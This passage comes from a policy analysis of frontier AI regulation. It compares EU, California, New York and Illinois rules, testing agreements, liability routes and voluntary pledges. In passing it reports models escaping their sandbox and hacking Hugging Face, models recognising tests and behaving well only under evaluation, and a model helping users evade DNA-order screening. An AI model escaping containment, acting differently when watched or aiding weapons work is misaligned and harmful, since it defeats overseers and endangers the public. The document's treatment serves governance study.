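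Mistral accepted the code, which requires a safety framework for any model in the systemic-risk group, even though it had signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 and, by METR's count, had not published a framework. Meta had published one voluntarily but rejected the code. One company may ignore a pledge but take a code backed by law more seriously, while another may accept a written plan but not a regulator's right to inspect it.

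For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

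On Abbott and colleagues' scales, both routes impose a legal obligation, but the EU delegates far more authority. The Commission can interpret the act's general duties and investigate on its own initiative, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines. The code adds some of the precision the act lacks. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, with broad duties in the law, a regulator that watches closely, and details that experts can revise. It depends on the AI Office having enough staff who understand the models.

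### One threshold in three texts

Legislators and the code's drafters both took over the capability threshold, and it lost some of its content each time.

The company version is the most concrete. Google defined one of its cybersecurity thresholds as a model giving significant help with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". Bommasani and colleagues quote this from the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. If a high-impact attack that used to cost $1 million would cost $100,000 with the model's help, the model has crossed the threshold. Google also set an earlier warning level, which Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. The company thought a revised version of the model might reach the threshold within a few months.

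Under the EU code, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it is. The code doesn't include Google's factor of ten or any similar number, but it requires every signatory to have some standard and act on it.

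SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds don't have to be measurable, so a company could probably comply by writing that senior staff will judge each model against a general description of danger.

The threshold gains legal force in California. If Google put its factor of ten into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then ignored it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The statute also requires every large developer to address capability thresholds, which were missing from three of the twelve voluntary frameworks METR examined in 2025.

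The more serious loss is in what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold. Nine of those twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but not when it would decide against deployment. The core of a safety framework was a rule that if a model crossed a threshold, the company would respond in a set way, and California made that response optional. The EU code kept a general version of the rule by requiring a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable to fix the problem before proceeding.

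*Learning from Abroad* (2000), an article by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh about how governments use policies from elsewhere, calls this kind of omission "incomplete transfer", in which the borrower leaves out something that was crucial to the original's success. It is not clear that halting conditions were crucial. Karnofsky came to think that Anthropic's strict version distorted the company's judgment, and he might not object to leaving it out. But METR and Christiano supported safety frameworks largely because they expected them to make a company stop when its safeguards fell short, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to stop.

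### New York and Illinois

Dolowitz and Marsh also distinguish four degrees of transfer:

- **Copying** is direct and complete transfer.
- **Emulation** takes the ideas behind a policy but not its details.
- **Combination** mixes several policies.
- **Inspiration** means that another policy prompts a change, but the result doesn't actually draw on it.

California emulated the companies, taking the idea of a framework but not any company's thresholds or tests. The EU's influence on SB 53 looks like inspiration at most. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the AI Act, but SB 53 has no code of practice, no regulator with the Commission's powers and no fine based on turnover.

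#### New York replaces its own text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially resembled SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

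In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins thought SB 53 might help the RAISE Act's supporters argue that New York should at least match California. New York did so, but mostly by reducing the act's requirements to California's level. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026.

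The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article. Even the legislature's statement of purpose follows California's. Both legislatures write that they intend to create more transparency and that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", though New York joins the two points with "and" where California uses "but".

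GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Hochul as saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a common benchmark for leading technology states. Her point about specificity is less convincing. The new text is clearer about which documents a company must produce, but it doesn't define unreasonable risk, and it removes the prohibition on releasing a model that poses such a risk.

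New York's final act combines California's text with some provisions from New York's earlier drafts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers must file a statement identifying their company and its owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the department's costs. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

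New York's new office may prove the most important of those pieces, because it could make a vague duty more precise without a new statute, if it has the expertise and its rules stay within the act. In California, even a small correction to SB 53's definitions requires a new statute.

#### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modeled on the laws in California and New York, and the act's text supports this.

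In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same ten framework topics as California's SB 53, in the same order and almost exactly the same words, though it requires publication on a "website" rather than an "internet website". The list is clearly copied. The 72-hour deadline, the company statement, the fee for administration and the higher penalty for repeat violations all match New York's law.

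From 2028, Illinois's act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with its framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". That phrase comes from the audit clause of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have started in 2030, two years after Illinois's.

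Illinois added its own protections. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Companies must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make them easier to check. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

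Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That is fair in that the auditor will verify that a company followed its framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is any good. Auditors must have access to experts in frontier model safety. These experts might notice a useless test, and they can recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but the act doesn't require the company to replace the test.

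Illinois also offers some support for the first-draft view that later laws will demand more than earlier ones. It is the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits. New York's act counts against that view, since the state weakened it to fit California's. Neither state set a minimum level of safety.

#### The four regimes compared

| | EU act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
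|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Signatories give the full version to the regulator and may publish only a summary | Publish and follow, since 2026 | Publish and follow, from 2027 | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Evaluation | Compulsory; signatories usually need independent evaluators | Company chooses its method and publishes a summary of results | Much as in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries |
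| Incident reporting | Signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

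New York's penalties in the table come from BillTrack50, and those for Illinois from the Senate-passed text.

The penalties differ more than anything else. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. Even 100 violations in California would bring at most $100 million in penalties. If postponing a model by a month would cost the company $500 million in sales, a fine of $1 million is unlikely to persuade it to wait. The state laws therefore rely heavily on the embarrassment of being caught, and on the trouble that a public finding might cause with customers, investors and other regulators.

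The differences between the states may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Because the ten topics are the same in all three states, a company has little reason to write a different framework for each. It will more likely publish one and report incidents everywhere by the earliest deadline.

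A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated certain developers as complying with one of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. SB 315 recognizes only equivalent federal rules, which must include independent audits at least as strict as its own.

If a company uses one framework for all three states, the Illinois audit could also help California enforce its law. ARI worried that California's Attorney General would have to rely mostly on journalists or whistleblowers to learn about violations. From 2028, the Attorney General will also be able to read a published audit of what is probably the same framework. If the Illinois auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised test, California would have evidence of a violation that its own law provides no routine way to discover.

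## Model evaluations, and the ways a practice binds without a new statute

The state laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks but let them choose their own tests. Outsiders were testing frontier models before any company had a safety framework, but in the United States they still do so mostly by invitation.

### From invited tests to government agreements

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In between, it invited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behavior. One group, which later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI did not let the group test the final version or train the model further to bring out its abilities.

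In July 2023, seven US companies promised the White House they would have outsiders test their models before release. That November, the UK set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to run such tests.

The United States then briefly made part of this compulsory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The reporting requirement started at 10^26 training operations, the threshold that SB 53 later used. An executive order can take effect faster than legislation, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025, after about 15 months.

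Voluntary agreements outlasted the order. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in August 2024, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards so its staff can see what the model itself can do.

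### Whether a company can refuse

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a second US program, focused on hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the program covers. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected "trusted partners". According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he thought it would stifle innovation.

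| Tester | What it tests | Terms | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Negotiated with each company | Yes |
| NSA and other agencies, under the June order | Hacking ability | A framework the White House has not published | On paper, yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking ability, among other risks | Agreed with the company | Yes |
| European Commission | Large-scale risks | The AI Act | No, since August 2026 |

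The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two weeks after that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could miss the threat.

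The Center often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Neither episode shows what happens to a company that declines a test. The Commerce Department acted before the testing process existed, apparently after another company warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without a statute behind it. An informal request is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to it has no order to contest in court.

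A government doesn't need a company's cooperation to test a chatbot that is already on sale. In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Such tests show whether the public safeguards work, but only after the model has been released.

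Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, which could add another check. The pledge is voluntary, though, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

### A test that changed a model

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation that affected what OpenAI released. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to several versions of the model on 26 October 2026. In one version, OpenAI had turned off the separate programs that screen for biological misuse, and another version had no biological safeguards.

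One test measured whether the model would help users get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models had refused every such request, even with the models' own screening programs off. The new model refused only 2.1 percent of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

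The versions with full public safeguards had refused every request from the start. The flaw would have mattered if someone had tricked the screening programs, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. OpenAI fixed the flaw because an outsider had found it.

This is better evidence against box-ticking than a published framework. But the fix took days and was apparently little burden to OpenAI. The schedule left three weeks between first access and release, so a problem that took three months to fix would have forced OpenAI to either delay the launch or release with the problem unfixed.

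### Why testing has hardened less than the framework

An official can visit a company's website to check whether it has published a framework. But a legislature that wants to require outside testing has to decide who tests, which versions of the model they get, how long they have, and what happens if they find a problem.

The first difficulty is access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the tester publishes. SecureBio chose its own methods, but it could test the version without safeguards only because OpenAI supplied it.

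Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published test for weapons knowledge could teach people about weapons or let developers train their models to pass it. But the secrecy under the June order goes much further. The White House finished its testing framework in August and still hadn't released it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Other companies, courts and state legislatures can't copy the framework without seeing it, so this kind of testing can become routine inside the government without becoming a standard anywhere else.

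Evaluation methods are also immature. Bengio and colleagues found that models can recognize tests, which makes a legal pass mark risky because a model might behave well only while being tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

There are also too few testers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests under the June order, has lost a third of its staff, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. The number of private testers has grown, but Brundage and colleagues list adding more without lowering quality among the most urgent problems.

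These difficulties are only part of the explanation. The EU code made outside evaluation the default even though its drafters faced all of them, and California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Companies have more reason to resist compulsory testing than a requirement to publish, because an outsider's finding could delay a product, while a company loses little by publishing a document it wrote itself.

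### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company says about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Judging practices this way goes beyond the audit that Illinois requires. Under their proposal, auditors could also choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's tests.

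They propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. At the second, auditors get more access to private information and examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

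To keep auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modeled on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Several contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from the demand these proposals would create, so the proposed minimum should be examined carefully, though they also know best what testers currently can't see.

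The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for the June order. The NSA's director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation would add assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would keep the final decision.

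All of this would take new rules or new institutions. Three older parts of the law can already give a voluntary practice some force.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, deception requires a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means "able to affect what the consumer decides".

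Suppose an AI company advertises that outside biologists test every model for four weeks, but it gives them three days. The FTC could argue that the company deceived customers who cared about safety. If the company had advertised only "appropriate external testing", deception would be much harder to prove. If it had made no promises about testing and done none, it probably would not have deceived anyone.

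This route therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, which makes a precise promise riskier. SB 53 requires a large developer to promise something, but the company still chooses the wording.

The FTC began using its powers on frontier safety in 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing materials, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). An investigator would need those materials to compare a company's claims with its conduct. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify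 in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The demands show that the FTC considers safety incidents a possible consumer-protection matter, but not that either company broke a promise or the law. They also leave open whether a safety framework, which few customers read, counts as a statement to consumers. The FTC had already asked OpenAI, in an earlier demand, how the company assesses risk before releasing a model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

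The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did with one against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency decided its complaint hadn't described a violation and that keeping the order would burden AI innovation. But the Rytr complaint was about what users could do with the tool, so the reversal doesn't rule out a more conventional case against a company that makes false claims about its own testing.

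### Common practice as a measure of care

Negligence law lets people sue when someone's carelessness injures them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that it already covers AI developers. As Wildeford summarizes their argument, a developer could be liable if:

- it carelessly builds a system that, for example, creates a damaging computer worm;
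- its system pursues a goal in a harmful way;
- it fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

Courts often decide what was reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers test for biological risks and experts think they should, a developer that skipped the tests will find it harder to defend itself. The practice has to be common but doesn't have to be universal. A voluntary pledge can therefore help set a legal standard even for companies that never signed it.

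Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

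The judge, Learned Hand, later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose testing costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. Testing then prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it looks careless even if none of its rivals test. The hard part for frontier AI is showing that testing lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point rather than a hundredth of one.

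The injured person enforces this standard, and only after the harm has happened. They also have to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, which could be very difficult if a terrorist used a chatbot along with textbooks and websites.

In a negligence case, a plaintiff can quote a company's own ambitious policy against it, although US courts usually treat such a policy as evidence and not as the legal standard. This gives companies a reason to promise less. But a company that promises nothing has less protection under negligence law than under consumer law, because the court can consider what its rivals do.

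Companies also share an interest in keeping common practice modest, and the evidence so far lets them dispute what counts as common. In METR's comparison, seven of twelve frameworks included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. A plaintiff could argue that this makes the practice common, while a defendant could answer that almost half the industry hadn't promised it. Either way, the court would want to know how many companies actually do it.

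### Conditions set by buyers and insurers

A customer can write a safety practice into a contract. A hospital might refuse to buy a model unless an independent tester has examined it, and might stop paying if the developer releases an untested update. CPO Magazine quotes a commentator who points out that the US government's voluntary cybersecurity frameworks gained force this way, once buyers, auditors and insurers began to expect them.

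Contracts tend to include specific promises because buyers want terms they can check. But these promises may stay private, so they spread a practice less than a published framework does. Only the buyer can enforce them, and a small buyer has little power over a company with hundreds of millions of users.

The largest buyers have that power, but they may not use it for safety. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Whatever the outcome, other developers have seen a government customer punish a company for keeping its restrictions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing power to promote safety instead, by requiring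 audits, especially in health care and defense.

An insurer can charge more, refuse coverage, or reject a claim if a developer didn't do what it said on its application. This rewards developers that make precise promises and keep them. It works only if the policy covers the harm, because an insurer that won't pay for an AI disaster has no reason to check whether anyone tested the model. Insurers have been asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry explicit coverage for AI risks.

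Buyers and insurers rarely have the expertise to write a contract's safety conditions themselves, so they need a technical standard to refer to. One candidate is AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments of AI. SecureBio reviewed its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra against it. AEF-1 covers how evaluators should work, so a contract would still have to specify what the developer does if they find a problem.

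## Whether pledges bring law nearer or put it off

Courts, buyers and insurers can give a company's promise some force, but only a legislature can bind companies that never made one. Pledges make such a law more likely on the first-draft view and delay it on the rival view. The best evidence comes from experiments on other industries. The United States has also had two large rounds of AI pledges, the first arranged by a White House that wanted regulation and the second by one that did not.

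### Experiments on voluntary action

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* on three groups that ask for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. The possible laws covered six issues, and some were severe, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks (Dana and Nadler, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, 2019).

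In an experiment of this kind, researchers randomly choose which participants learn that companies have started a voluntary program, then ask everyone whether they support the law. Committed environmentalists are equally likely to be in either group, so if support is lower among those who heard about the program, hearing about it is probably the reason.

The programs reduced interest in strict regulation among all three groups. The drop among activists is surprising, because people who already campaign for a cause ought to be hard to satisfy. The officials' response may matter more for AI, since a few committee chairs who found a pledge sufficient could stall a bill, even if no voters changed their minds.

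In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra suggested a parallel in finance, where circuit breakers, which pause stock trading when prices fall sharply, may help the industry avoid a tax.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) describes a survey experiment with 1,564 people on a question that Switzerland was putting to a referendum. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it by much.

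Dana and Nadler found that when a company announces a voluntary change, the announcement can also increase support for a law, though the effect depended on the participant's politics. Their two studies looked at practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. People who hear such an announcement may conclude that the problem is being dealt with, or they may notice for the first time that there is a problem.

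These results may conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and his coauthors asked about laws stricter than what companies had volunteered to do, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice that companies had adopted. A voluntary safety framework could therefore make people more willing to require frameworks, as SB 53 does, but less willing to let a regulator block a release. Pledges would then bring a law nearer, as the first-draft view holds, but keep it weak, as the ceiling claim holds.

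AI companies start with little public trust. Less than three weeks after the first White House pledges, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 percent of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, while 56 percent supported a federal AI agency and 14 percent opposed one. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 65 percent of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. The institute is an advocacy group and also commissioned the 2023 poll. But Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, also found distrust, with only 9.1 percent saying the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public.

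If people respond mostly to credible initiatives, an AI pledge shouldn't reduce voters' support for a law much. But three years after that 2023 poll, the United States still had no federal AI agency, so something other than a lack of voter support may be holding up a federal law.

### The pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow outside testing of their models, protect them against theft, report publicly on what each model could and couldn't do, and develop ways to label AI-generated content. They have kept these promises unevenly. In the text of the pledges, the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on much the same issues took effect.

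President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, about three months after the pledges, and its reporting requirement made part of the pledge compulsory. This sequence fits the first-draft view, but the White House had said when it announced the pledges that it was already drafting an order, so they weren't the reason it began. They may still have shaped the order or made companies less inclined to fight it.

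Congress didn't follow with a statute. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but it never became law. A critic could argue that the pledges and the order made a statute seem less urgent. The drawback of having no statute became clear when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But Congress rarely passes major technology laws, so its inaction in 2023 doesn't need a special explanation.

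### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page document also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes what it asks of them:

- controls that monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends;
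- enough authority for the responsible staff to stop models from hacking other systems;
- assessment by outside evaluators;
- an independent board committee to review internal reports on the controls.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. He said outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, saw the companies' greater knowledge as a reason for governments to hire people who could examine the models.

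In December the White House's AI task force added dates, including the one for hiring auditors. LaCasse says in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that internal safety teams are also due by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The dates make the pledge more precise on Abbott and colleagues' scales, but not much more obligatory. They also make failure easier to see, because a company without a board committee on 1 February will have missed the deadline.

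Binding federal rules made no comparable progress. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump is still opposed to federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president, on the day of the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

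This fits the prediction that officials who oppose legislation will cite pledges as a reason. But the administration opposed legislation before the accord, so the accord can't have caused that opposition, though it may have made it easier to defend.

People can support the same pledge while hoping for opposite outcomes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies signed the accord, both called it "a start", and its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also welcomed the accord, but as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

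In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, asking for strong security standards for autonomous AI agents. Their letter suggests that a pledge might also slow legislation because, once the White House has a body running a voluntary program, legislators can send it requests they might otherwise have written into a bill. This is only one letter, though, and senators often write letters and bills on the same subject.

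| | Pledges of July 2023 | Joint Commitment of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven | Six |
| Main safety promises | Testing before release, protection against theft, public reports | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board oversight |
| White House's plans at the time | Already drafting an executive order | Opposed to federal legislation |
| What followed | Compulsory reporting, revoked in January 2025 | Deadlines with no known penalty |

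The table suggests that whether a pledge brings law nearer or delays it depends more on the government's plans than on the pledge itself. Biden's White House used a pledge as a stopgap until an executive order was ready, while Trump's used one instead of a law. Even so, a pledge could make either plan easier to carry out.

Britain produced a looser pledge in December 2026. After King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted ten principles. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories of these Dumfries House Principles. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They seem unlikely to speed up or delay legislation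 much, because wording this general gives legislators little to copy and probably wouldn't convince a doubtful voter that a law is unnecessary.

### Incidents as a rival explanation

Perhaps legislators respond to accidents, and pledges make little difference. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

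None of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI voluntarily revealed it, so the evidence for strengthening the statute did not come from the reporting that "trust but verify" relies on.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The company wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

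OpenAI's change of position is good evidence that an incident can increase support for regulation, even from a company that would have to comply. However, OpenAI probably risked little by making the request. It was already rewriting its own safety rules because of the hack, so the new duties might have burdened its rivals more. California's legislature also ended its session ten days after the request, which left little time for a new bill in 2026.

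Incidents can't be the whole explanation. California enacted SB 53 and the European Commission published its code in 2025, before any AI company had disclosed an incident like this one. The most visible federal response to the 2026 incidents was another pledge, and Basu describes that accord as making self-regulation the government's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

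A serious incident can also lead companies to pledge more. In the preemption model, companies offer more when the threat of a law rises, and a serious incident raises that threat. The accord called for outside evaluators and board oversight two months after the hack, roughly as the model predicts. It is less clear that the companies feared a federal law while the president opposed one. They may have been more worried about state laws, the next Congress or lawsuits. OpenAI already faces a class action over the hack, which Duball reports was filed under California's computer fraud law.

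### What federal bills take from company practice

Congress was still deadlocked on frontier AI safety in early December 2026. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. Their bill shows how a federal law could use company practice without adopting the companies' own standards.

Their bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day, so 30 days of violations would cost at least $30 million, far above SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

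Companies already use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The bill adopts this practice but makes the government responsible for it, rather than relying on a safety framework that the company writes for itself. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight based partly on what it learned from the tests, which is similar to the aim of "trust but verify".

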